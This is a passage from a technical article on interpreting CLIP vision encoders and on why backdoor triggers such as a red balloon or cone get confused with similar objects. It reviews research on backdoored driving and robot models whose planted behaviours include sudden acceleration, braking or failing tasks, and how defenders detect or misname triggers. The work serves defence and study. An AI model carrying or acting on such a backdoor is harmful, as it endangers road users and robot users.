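Some of the barrier's 0.13 contribution to the "traffic cone" score may have nothing to do with cones, because a prominent object can contribute to the score of almost any prompt. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore subtract the average heatmap over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes. If the barrier contributes 0.09 to the average prompt's score, only 0.04 is specific to "traffic cone".

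The table breaks this score down exactly, but it doesn't predict what the score would be without the barrier. Subtracting the barrier's 0.13 leaves 0.11, which ignores how removing the barrier from the scene would change the attention shares and the contributions of the other patches. The regions also aren't fully separate. By the last four layers, the vector of a barrier patch has taken in information from the rest of the picture, so part of the contribution credited to the barrier may come from the road.

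The heatmaps tend to fall on the object named in the prompt when it is in the image. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked outlines, they correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. This test doesn't show what the heatmaps look like when the object is absent.

### What individual heads respond to

To find out what a head does, Gandelsman and colleagues collected its output for many images and compared it with 3,498 short descriptions. Their algorithm picks the description along which the output varies most, removes that description's direction from the data, and repeats. It assigned descriptions of colours, such as "Image with a red color", to one late head of ViT-L/14. It assigned shapes, numbers of objects, or places such as an "Urban subway station" to others. Many heads had no clear theme. The labels are correlations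 because they only describe how a head's output varies from image to image.

The researchers then tested the location heads on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine land birds and water birds with backgrounds of either kind. On the worst combination of bird and background, ViT-L/14 was right 47.7% of the time. Replacing the direct contributions of the location heads with their averages raised accuracy to 72.9%, so these contributions caused some of the errors. However, removing ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so about 15 points of the gain depend on the choice of heads. Accuracy rose less in the largest model, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

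The heads can also be used to compare two images. A red balloon and a red traffic light may have similar outputs in the colour and shape heads but different ones in the object heads. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved images by the output of a single head, and got matches in colour from one head and in the number of objects from another. The similarities for each head don't add up to the similarity of the whole embeddings, because the dot product of two embeddings also includes products between the outputs of different heads.

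### Dividing the score into object and context

Kazmierczak and colleagues start from the same sum in CHILI, the method that raised their detection of absent parts slightly above chance. They want to keep the contributions from the object and discard those from its surroundings.

First, CHILI smooths each head's heatmap with a median filter. This removes isolated patches with extreme values, in which Vision Transformers tend to store information about the whole image. It then marks the patches above the heatmap's average and compares them with the true outline of the concept, using training images that contain it. The overlap (IoU) is the area that both share divided by the area that either covers. Each head gets the weight

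$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-e^{-\beta\,\text{IoU}}\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and the average is over the training images. A head whose heatmaps match the outlines well gets a high weight. CHILI counts the fraction $w_{l,h}$ of the head's smoothed heatmap as object and the remaining $1-w_{l,h}$ as context.

In the road works example, suppose that the object heads have a weight of 0.6, the colour heads 0.4 and the location heads 0.1. Ignoring the smoothing, the object part of the score is

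$$0.6\times0.085+0.4\times0.050+0.1\times0.065\approx0.078$$

The barrier contributes 0.060 of this, or 77%, up from 65% of the 0.200 before the division. CHILI has reduced the road's influence but increased the barrier's share, because each head has one weight for all its patches. A head that is good at locating cones keeps its high weight when it responds to a barrier. The training images can't correct this, since each one contains the concept in question.

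CHILI also assumes that every head has a fixed role and that indirect effects are negligible. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the first assumption somewhat reductive and cite both as possible reasons the separation is incomplete.

In segmentation, CHILI raised the average overlap with the true outline from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects and from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts. The 57.1% is Kazmierczak and colleagues' figure for the undivided heatmap of Gandelsman and colleagues, who had reported 54.5%. The 3.1-point improvement for whole objects is thus about as large as the 2.6-point difference between the two reports of the same method.

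Classifying images using only the object part lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. This suggests that the object part contains most of the information these classifiers need, though the context also helps slightly. The weights are based on a correlation between heatmaps and outlines. Kazmierczak and colleagues didn't remove an object or its surroundings from a picture to check that the two parts respond as their names suggest.

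### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

A head can respond to many things at once, and so can a single neuron, which may fire for both mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder tries to replace such mixtures with a larger set of features that each have one meaning. It receives a vector $v$ from the encoder and computes

$$a=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a+b$$

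The list $a$ contains the activation of every feature, $\hat v$ is the reconstruction of the original vector $v$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Training commonly minimises $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$, where a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features. Other versions keep only the largest activations. CLIP's own weights don't change, and training needs no labels.

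Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such networks on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs. To measure whether a feature has a single meaning, they developed the monosemanticity score:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The score is therefore an average similarity that gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

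In 1,000 comparisons of two sets of images, people chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on one concept 82.8% of the time. They did so only 56.6% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

The best original neuron in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.82 in an autoencoder with no more features than the layer had neurons, and a perfect 1.00 in one with 64 times as many features. About 90% of the smaller autoencoder's features scored higher than the original neurons, but typical scores were lower in the larger autoencoder than in the smaller one.

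A high score doesn't rule out confusion, for two reasons. First, DINOv2 may also represent red balloons and red traffic lights as similar, in which case a feature that fires on both could still score well. Second, reconstructing the embedding from at most about 20 active features per image captured 66.8% of its variance, so the difference between two objects could lie in the third that the features miss.

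### What a feature's top images leave out

Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most. But a feature whose top 20 images all show traffic cones may also fire on other objects.

Suppose 1,000 photographs in a collection show cones and each activates the feature at 10. Another 1,500 show barriers without cones and activate it at 3, and the rest don't activate it. The 20 photographs with the highest activations all show cones, and so do the top 1,000. But a detector that fires whenever the activation is above 2 gives 1,000 correct alarms and 1,500 false ones, a precision of 40%. A threshold of 5 would remove the false alarms in this example. In real photographs, though, a small or half-hidden cone may also activate the feature at 3, and a detector with the higher threshold would miss it.

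The monosemanticity score takes weaker activations into account. If two cones or two barriers have a similarity of 0.8 and a cone and a barrier have a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.59, compared with 0.80 for a feature that fires only on cones. The lower score is a warning, but it doesn't show that barriers are the cause. Drawing images at random from each range of activation would show the barriers. If the test images contained no barriers, the score would still be 0.80.

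*VisualScratchpad* describes a case of features firing on the wrong object. It attaches a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to the CLIP encoder of a LLaVA model. The model answered "sitting" when asked whether an elderly person in a photograph was sitting or standing. The person was standing with a walking frame, but features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Removing these features changed the answer to "standing", so they had caused the mistake, at least in this photograph.

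Two other cases show different problems. In one, the model said a cup was on a surface when it was on a mittened hand. Glove features were active, and the model answered correctly when the question mentioned a mitten. This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't change the features, and the new wording gave the model a hint. In the last case, the model described an ambiguous drawing as a duck although rabbit features were also active. Weakening the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features made it describe a rabbit. All three are single examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

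### Differences between layers

The features also depend on the layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons rather than autoencoder features in four Vision Transformers, including CLIP. Colours were the most common labels in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant later. Places kept a roughly constant share throughout CLIP, so these results don't support a separate final stage for scenes. About a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers had activity labels, such as fishing or cooking, which may describe a scene as much as an object.

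Colour may still be present even though the last layer has no colour neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues found a late attention head for colour, and CLIP can usually name the colour of a single object. The neuron labels are also correlations, and they come from a method that uses CLIP to match images with words. If CLIP confuses cones with barriers, this method could label a barrier neuron "cone".

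In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how features affect the output. They trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, set one feature at a time to a high value and measured how the scores for thousands of words changed. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 shifted the output clearly towards one or a few words. Most of the others had little effect or a very diffuse one. So a feature that fires on barriers may have no noticeable influence on the cone score, and a label based on the images that activate it most can't alone show whether it does.

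Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features for backgrounds and for written words, and found that this worked best in the middle layers. This is compatible with the finding by Gandelsman and colleagues that the last four attention layers make up most of the embedding, because that finding covers only direct contributions. A feature in a middle layer can cause a mistake by changing what the later heads receive, so the error may start in an earlier layer than the heads that add it to the score.

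### Features that contribute more than expected

Looking through thousands of features by hand for the one behind a mistake is impractical. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, automated much of the search. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP's final class token and estimated how much each feature contributes to a prompt score $y$:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

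The contribution of feature $j$ is approximately how much the score would fall if that feature were switched off. The researchers checked this estimate by switching features off, and the score fell much faster when they started with the highest-ranked features than when they chose features at random. The contributions are therefore evidence that the features causally affect the score within the last step of the encoder, but they don't show what made the features fire.

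For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each feature's contribution to the class score over about 200 images of the class. They then took images of other classes that also scored high for the same prompt. They treated a feature as suspicious if its contribution $R_j$ to such an image's score was more than three standard deviations above the mean, or $(R_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j>3$. For example, a feature for striped boards might contribute an average of 0.010 to the "traffic cone" score of cone photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If it contributes 0.026 to a barrier's "traffic cone" score, it is four standard deviations above the mean and therefore suspicious.

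This search can miss a typical case of co-occurrence. A feature for road works may contribute as much to photographs of cones as to photographs of road works without cones. Its contribution to the false detection is then normal for the class, so the rule doesn't flag it.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the flagged features by hand and found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. The table gives the number of each kind and the effect of a fuller prompt, which uses a longer class name and standard phrases such as "an image of a ...". They measured the effect as the change in AUC, the probability that a real image of the class scores higher than one of the misleading images.

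| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with a fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Written words in the image | 21 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Some errors come from words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. A fuller description often resolves these errors, but it made no difference to those caused by spurious correlations, the group closest to a cone detector that fires at road works. The counts don't show how common each kind of error is in ordinary use, because the search started from ImageNet's classes and photographs.

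Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings. These handled ambiguous words and written text much better than prompts did, but spurious correlations misled them more. This is probably because a classifier trained on ImageNet can use anything that accompanies a class there, while a prompt's direction comes from a much wider range of pictures and captions. The comparison may somewhat favour prompts, because the misleading images included 50 known ImageNet artefacts.

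Dreyer and colleagues found such a shortcut in a linear classifier they trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers made the images redder and changed nothing else, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which confirms that the colour influenced the decision. They then trained a second classifier after randomly shifting the embeddings along the direction for red, and its accuracy on melanomas fell by only 5.1 points in the same test. A probe for red balloons could learn a similar shortcut if few of its negative examples contained anything red.

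### Masking a region

A researcher can check whether the barrier causes the high cone score by preventing the encoder from using the barrier's patches. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, apply this method to clusters of patches. They sort an image's patches into clusters, for example seven, by the similarity of their vectors. They then set the attention to one cluster's patches to zero in every layer and head, run the encoder again, and repeat this for each cluster. The drop in the prompt score measures how much the score depended on that cluster.

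Unlike subtraction in the table of contributions, this includes indirect effects and lets the remaining patches take over the attention the barrier had received. In the road works example, the score might therefore fall from 0.24 to 0.16 instead of 0.11. The drop of 0.08 would be evidence that the barrier's patches caused part of the score, but it wouldn't show whether the barrier's shape, stripes or association with cones was responsible.

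Agarwal and colleagues used the method to investigate why CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies images. They compared the influential regions with outlines of the main object and classed each error as coming from the object or the background. They attributed only 9.1% of the errors to the background on ImageNet, and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds. Confusion between visually similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a kind of gibbon), accounted for 46.6% of the errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals. GPT-4o judged which classes looked similar.

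These results suggest that resemblance causes many more classification errors than backgrounds do. But when Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of background, accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Both findings can be true because a background can help CLIP classify an object correctly. In one photograph, CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, mainly from the water. That reliance on the water would show up as an error only if the water were removed. Some of the drop may also come from flaws in the edited pictures.

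The 9.1% is of little use for estimating how often a cone detector fires at road works without cones, because ImageNet's photographs nearly always contain an object of the correct class, whereas a false detection reports an object that isn't there. A barrier could also be the main object in a photograph of such road works. Under this analysis, the mistake would then count as caused by the object, even if the encoder links barriers to cones only because they often appear together.

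## False detections of a backdoor trigger

Suppose a red balloon sets off a backdoor in a driving model. The planted behaviour appears only if the model itself recognises the balloon. A defender who suspects this trigger may also run a monitor, a separate detector that checks the camera images for balloons. People could call either process trigger detection, but one can misclassify a red traffic light as a balloon when the other does not.

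If the model mistakes the traffic light for the trigger, the car may accelerate, but if only the monitor makes that mistake, the defender gets a false alarm and the car drives normally. The defender can inspect and change the monitor's score and threshold. The backdoored model has no visible threshold, so researchers have to infer its errors from its behaviour. Its false activation rate therefore can't be used as the error rate of a monitor.

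### Why objects make imprecise triggers

A digital noise pattern can be the same in every image, but a physical object looks different depending on distance, angle and light. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha et al., 2025) used a vase as the trigger for a simulated household robot. The trigger still worked when only part of the vase was visible, and when the room held several vases that looked different. To respond to so many views, a model has to treat a region of feature space as the trigger, and similar objects may fall inside that region.

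In this invented example, making a backdoor more sensitive to its trigger also causes more false activations. Suppose the model's internal responses to red balloons and red traffic lights both follow bell curves, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for the balloons, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the lights. If the planted behaviour appears whenever the response exceeds 8.3, it appears for 80% of the balloons and about 1.4% of the lights. Lowering the threshold to 6.7 raises these rates to 95% and 13%. A threshold low enough to include 99% of the balloons also includes 41% of the lights.

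The overlap isn't inevitable, because a region can be wide in the directions that correspond to lighting and distance but narrow in the direction that separates balloons from traffic lights. How narrow it is depends on whether the encoder represents that difference and how the rest of the model learned to use it.

### An early test on driving images

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) published early measurements in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They asked backdoored versions of two 2023 multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, for driving advice. LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder, which stayed frozen, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA-CLIP, another CLIP-style encoder. Each version had one trigger object and one planted behaviour, advising the car either to suddenly brake or to suddenly accelerate.

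The test used 1,000 front-camera frames that the models had not seen in training, taken from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The table shows the percentage of unmodified frames for which each version gave the planted advice.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Balloon | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
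| Football | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Rose | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With the trigger added to the frames by an image editor, the planted advice appeared in 57% to 90% of cases.

The balloon figure for acceleration is uncertain. The main results give LLaVA-1.5 a false activation rate of 1.1% and a success rate of 89.5%, but a later comparison in the same paper lists 0.3% and 83.3% for what should be the same setting, and the introduction also uses 0.3%. The two results may come from separate training runs, but Ni and colleagues don't explain the difference. The figures for braking agree.

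### What the driving test measured

Some of the "brake" answers may be ordinary driving advice rather than responses to a supposed trigger. A driving model should sometimes advise hard braking, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the test would count that advice as a false activation. This probably explains much of the MiniGPT-4 result. Its braking rates are between 2.3% and 3.5% for every trigger, while its acceleration rates never exceed 0.3%. Confusion between the trigger and other objects would not obviously explain why the braking versions have higher rates. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't show this pattern, averaging 1.6% for braking and 1.4% for acceleration. Running the original models on the same frames would show how much ordinary braking advice to subtract.

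Some activations for the cone may also be correct responses to real cones in the test frames. Traffic cones are one of the ten object classes in nuScenes's standard detection benchmark, so the dataset contains them, and Ni and colleagues don't mention removing frames with real cones from the test. The 3.7% could therefore include correct recognitions, mistakes at roadblocks and ordinary braking advice, in unknown proportions.

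Results from the two cone versions of LLaVA-1.5 roughly limit how many of the detections could have been correct. The acceleration version activated on 16 of the 1,000 frames. If it recognised real cones as often as edited ones (87.6% of the time), at most about 18 frames contained a cone. Either cones were rare in this sample, or the model missed many of them, perhaps because they were small. The braking version activated on 37 frames, so at least 21 of those didn't activate the acceleration version. Sorting the 37 frames by hand would take a few minutes and reveal more about confusion between cones and roadblocks than the percentage does.

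The true balloon rate could be higher than the observed 0.3%. Three activations in 1,000 frames give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%, and even zero in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.37%. These ranges assume independent frames and should be wider if several frames came from the same drive.

They also apply only to frames like those in the test, which nobody selected for red traffic lights or roadblocks. If 60 of the 1,000 frames had a clearly visible red light and all three activations occurred in those frames, the rate for red lights would be 5%. With only six such frames, it would be 50%. The activations may equally have had nothing to do with traffic lights. The test therefore gives an average for ordinary driving and doesn't measure the confusion between red balloons and red lights.

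The frames with triggers were edited and the frames without them weren't, so the models may have learned to respond partly to traces of the editing. That would make them look more selective than they are. Editing traces can't fully explain the results, because the balloon trigger also worked in 92% of real photographs of people holding a red balloon. But those photographs all contained the trigger, so they can't be used to measure the false activation rate.

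### The encoder does not set the rate

Ni and colleagues also trained other versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different methods and the same frozen CLIP encoder. When the planted answers had a fixed wording, the balloon versions activated on 34.9% and 37.6% of the unmodified frames. When training left out the matching frames without a trigger, the rates were 96.3% and 99.9%.

The encoder produced the same vectors for any given frame in all these versions, so the range of false activation rates from 0.3% to 99.9% must come from the rest of the model. A model that activates on nearly every frame has barely learned to use the trigger, which is different from confusing red lights with balloons. A high false activation rate is therefore evidence that CLIP represents two objects as similar only if the activations are concentrated on frames containing one of them.

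If a model responds to 80% of the frames with a balloon and to 0.3% of the others, the encoder's patch vectors must contain enough information to separate most of those frames, but they may still not separate a balloon from a red light.

### Training with paired images

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of paired images more directly, using simulated household robots. Each pair showed the same scene with and without the trigger, which was a knife in one set of tasks and a vase in the other. They counted a false activation when a robot's written reasoning followed the planted behaviour even though the trigger had never been in view. The table gives the percentage of runs without the trigger that had a false activation.

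| Model | Knife, no pairs | Knife, with pairs | Vase, no pairs | Vase, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 50.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | not tested | 19.5 | not tested |

None of these models is known to use an unchanged CLIP encoder. Qwen2-VL's encoder started out as a CLIP model, and InternVL3's was derived from a larger encoder that learned partly by matching images with captions. Both were then trained further with a language model. OpenAI hasn't described GPT-4o's encoder.

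Each set of tasks had 100 test scenarios without the trigger. Zero activations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Some of the percentages, such as 81.3%, can't come from exactly 100 runs, so fewer runs may have counted, which would make the uncertainty larger. The knife test was also easier than the vase test, because its images had boxes drawn around the relevant objects and the vase images didn't.

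The drop to zero is still far too large to be due to chance, and ignoring the trigger doesn't explain it. The share of runs in which the robot completed the planted task rose from 47.6% to 77.9% for Qwen2-VL with the knife, and from 69.0% to 80.8% for InternVL3 with the vase. Qwen2-VL did miss many vases, though. Its F1 score there, which combines precision with the share of triggers found, was only 0.721. If all its activations were correct, it responded in about 56% of the cases where it should have.

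These results suggest that a trigger can work across many views without ordinary rooms activating it. The knife trigger worked 92.3% of the time in places where the training images had never shown it, such as bathrooms and gardens, so the models weren't relying on a kitchen in the background. But the images without a trigger had no knife or vase, and Zhan and colleagues didn't replace the knife with a spatula or the vase with a bottle. The models may therefore still mistake similar objects for the trigger, despite the rate of zero.

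### Distractors with a similar colour or shape

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test by placing other objects in a simulated robot arm's scene and measuring how often the arm completed its task. The trigger was a red mug in the arm's view, and the planted behaviour was failing at the current task. The detailed tests used OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model whose image encoder combines SigLIP with DINOv2. The ranges in the table cover different test conditions, such as the angle of the mug.

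| Added objects | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Red mug (the trigger) | 0% to 1.9% |
| Orange mug | 64.9% to 82.9% |
| Purple mug | 80.6% to 93.5% |
| Yellow mug | 92.2% to 98.2% |
| Green, blue or cyan mug | 94.5% to 99.1% |
| Red object of another shape | 81.3% to 100% |
| Blue mug with a red capsule or box | 94.4% to 95.4% |

The original model completed 97.9% of its tasks with distractors in view, so orange mugs lowered the success rate by 15 to 33 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the orange mug may have activated the backdoor because its colour is close to red.

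The table reports task success, so false activation rates can only be estimated roughly from it. If every activation lowers task success as much as the red mug does, and the arm otherwise performs like the original model, then orange mugs activated the backdoor in about 15% to 34% of the runs, and red objects of other shapes did so in up to 17%. The real rates could be higher if the arm often completes the task despite a weak activation, or lower if orange mugs also reduced the original model's success more than other objects did.

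Averaged over all distractors, success fell only from 97.9% to 92.7%, but one similar object caused failures several times as often as the average distractor. A tester who saw only the average would therefore underestimate the effect of similar objects. The researchers had included orange mugs among the distractors when they built the backdoor, but this didn't fully prevent the confusion.

In the last row of the table, a blue mug beside a red box has both the colour and the shape of the trigger, but on different objects, and it had little effect. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that image features can record which colour belongs to which shape. Recording this should be easier in OpenVLA-OFT than in CLIP's single embedding, because OpenVLA-OFT uses patch vectors and a patch usually covers only one of the objects.

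It is hard to say where a red traffic light would fall in such a table if the trigger were a red balloon. Like the orange mug, the traffic light has roughly the same shape and nearly the same colour as the trigger, but it is a different kind of object. The encoder and the simulated scenes also differ from a CLIP-based model and a real street.

### A balloon figure that isn't about vision

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports false rates of 4.8% for a kite and 8.6% for a balloon. These aren't the same kind of measurement. In the system studied, a language model writes a short program from the user's instruction, and other models run the program on images. The backdoor activates only when the instruction contains a certain word and the image contains a certain object.

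The 8.6% false rate is how often the language model, GPT-3.5, wrote a backdoored program when the instruction didn't contain the trigger word. GPT-3.5 writes the program before the system examines any picture, so no image encoder is involved. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the system mistakes another object for a balloon.

Liu and colleagues tested real vehicles with no visual trigger in view, though they don't name the image encoder. A full-size vehicle had no collisions in 10 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 31%. A small laboratory vehicle failed 20% to 25% of its tasks, but it also failed about 23% when the instruction contained no trigger word, so ordinary driving errors are a more likely cause than false detections.

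### How false activation can expose a backdoor

If a backdoor also responds to things other than its trigger, a tester can notice it without guessing the trigger. With a false activation rate of 0.3%, a test on 100 suitable images has a 26% chance of producing at least one activation, and a test on 1,000 images has a 95% chance. The tester is likely to notice advice to accelerate towards a red light, but could miss an activation that produces advice to brake there, because braking is the right response.

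False activations can also disrupt ordinary work. In the vase environment, Qwen2-VL completed 32% of the ordinary tasks after training without a backdoor, 17% with a backdoor trained without pairs, and 34% with a backdoor trained with pairs. A user might reject the second version for its poor performance without suspecting a backdoor.

In the robots that Zhan and colleagues tested, a false activation could even reveal the trigger's name. For example, a robot might write that it sees a knife and that a rule about knives applies, when no knife is in view. A model that outputs only an action or a short piece of driving advice would not reveal the trigger this way.

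The absence of false activations is much weaker evidence. In the version of MiniGPT-4 backdoored to accelerate at a cone, the backdoor activated on none of the 1,000 unmodified frames but on 66.8% of the frames with an added cone. A precise backdoor can easily pass a large test that never includes its trigger.

### How a defender can name the wrong trigger

A false activation can lead a defender to mistake another object for the attacker's trigger. Suppose a defender runs a model with a balloon backdoor on 10,000 street photographs, of which 1,000 show a red traffic light and four show a red balloon. The backdoor activates on 4% of the traffic light photographs and on all four balloon photographs. Traffic lights appear in 40 of the 44 photographs that activate it, so the defender may well conclude that red traffic lights are the trigger.

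The mistake comes from comparing counts instead of activation rates, which are 4% for traffic lights and 100% for balloons. Even if the photographs contain no balloons, the low rate for traffic lights is a useful warning, because the real triggers in the driving test worked in more than half of the edited frames. A candidate that works in one photograph out of 25 is more likely to resemble the trigger than to be the trigger itself.

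Automatic searches for a trigger can go wrong in a similar way. One method, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off the planted behaviour. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. But when the trigger is an object, an input that works isn't necessarily the one the attacker chose. The search could end with a round red patch that looks as much like a balloon as a traffic light.

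A model may also seem to have a backdoor when no attacker has planted one. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that come from misleading shortcuts in the training data, such as associating cows with grass. If a model accelerates at some red lights, those lights could be a planted trigger, be similar to one, or set off an ordinary flaw.

Changing one property at a time would help separate these explanations. The defender could replace the traffic light with a red balloon, a green light and a plain red disc, keeping the position and size the same, and compare the activation rates. The mug results show why testing one candidate isn't enough. Someone who tried only orange mugs would see the arm fail in up to a third of its tasks and might name the orange mug as the trigger, but a red mug would raise the failure rate to nearly 100%.

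A defender who mistakes the trigger for a red traffic light might retrain the model to behave properly at red traffic lights. The model may then pass every later test with traffic lights and still respond to balloons. The retraining might even remove the false activations that had exposed the backdoor, much as the paired images did. Ni and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both found that enough further training on ordinary images reduced the attack's success to about zero, which is some evidence against this worry. However, neither group tested retraining aimed at the wrong object.

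If the defender's monitor uses a CLIP-style encoder, it may also detect a balloon in the photographs of red lights that activated the backdoored model. The defender would then count those false activations as correct and believe that the backdoor responds only to balloons. Agreement between two detectors with similar encoders is weak evidence that a balloon is present, so a person should look at the photographs that caused the activations.

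## Building and testing a detector on CLIP features

A detector for a rare object needs an extremely low false positive rate if a person has to look at every alarm. For example, a detector might search a million frames from a car's camera for red balloons.

| What the frame shows | Frames | Share on which the detector fires | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red balloon | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Red traffic light | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
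| Neither | 899,990 | 0.1% | 900 |

The detector gives about 2,900 false alarms. Although this is a false positive rate of only 0.29%, the precision is 0.33%, or about 300 false alarms for each correct detection.

The average also hides the effect of red lights, which appear in 10% of the frames but cause 69% of the false alarms. The detector fires on frames with red lights 20 times as often as on other frames without a balloon, so the overall rate depends on the route. The same detector would have a false positive rate of 0.10% on a motorway with a red light in one frame out of 1,000, and 0.86% in a city centre with red lights in 40% of the frames.

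Even if the detector fired on red lights as rarely as on everything else, it would still give 1,000 false alarms, and its precision would be only 0.94%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

The 2% false alarm rate for red lights is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second and the car waits 30 seconds at each light. The 100,000 frames then come from about 333 stops, and the 2,000 false alarms could all come from seven stops if the detector fired in every frame. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 2.1%, while counting stops instead gives about 1% to 4%. The ten balloon frames may also show a single balloon in view for one second.

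Waiting for several alarms in a row won't help much in this case, because it removes random errors but not a mistake that repeats for 30 seconds. Grouping the alarms does help the person checking them, who then reviews seven stops instead of 2,000 frames.

### A test for particular confusions

A tester can start by listing objects and scenes that are likely to cause false alarms.

| Reason for the confusion | Hard negatives for a red balloon | Hard negatives for a traffic cone |
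|---|---|---|
| Looks | Red traffic lights, brake lights, round red signs | Orange bins, striped posts, party hats |
| Meaning | Blue balloons, kites, party streamers | Barriers, bollards, warning triangles |
| Company | Parties and street fairs without balloons | Road works without cones |

Each group needs its own false positive rate, along with the number of independent scenes used to measure it. If a detector never fires in 370 independent scenes, its true rate for that group could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 370,000 scenes. The hand-picked groups therefore show which mistakes to expect, but only a large amount of ordinary footage can establish the overall rate.

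The list will miss some confusions, because nobody would think to test a leopard detector on pictures of beads. The tester can find more by running the detector on a large unlabelled collection and looking at the highest-scoring photographs. The ones that fool the detector belong in a separate group, because photographs chosen for that reason can't be used to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

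Scene and object also need to vary independently. If every cone in the test stands at road works and every picture without a cone shows an empty road, a detector that recognises road works will get a perfect score. A better test has road works and car parks, each with and without cones. Comparing the false positive rates on the two sets without cones shows how much the scene raises the rate. If the tester removes cones with an image editor, the other photographs need similar edits, or the detector may respond to traces of the editing.

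The photographs used for training, for choosing the threshold and for the final test should all come from different places. A probe usually performs better on the scenes it was trained on, so a threshold chosen on those scenes will be wrong for new ones.

Training and test data can easily overlap by accident. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator that picks each traffic scenario by dividing a seed number by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 scenarios, their test seeds of 10,000 to 10,019 produced scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. The methods they compared looked equally bad, and a difference appeared only after they raised the number of scenarios to 10,000.

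But their own formula still maps those seeds to scenarios 0 to 19 under the new setting. The corrected test may be cleaner only because a policy that trains on 10,000 scenarios sees each one less often. Looking at the actual scenes, or searching for near-duplicates between the sets, is safer than relying on seed numbers.

### Competing prompts

The easiest remedy is to add a second prompt that names the similar object. The detector then fires only if the score for "a photo of a red balloon" exceeds the score for "a photo of a red traffic light" by some margin. In Cohen and colleagues' test with toys and other look-alikes, a competing prompt raised accuracy from 69% to 81%.

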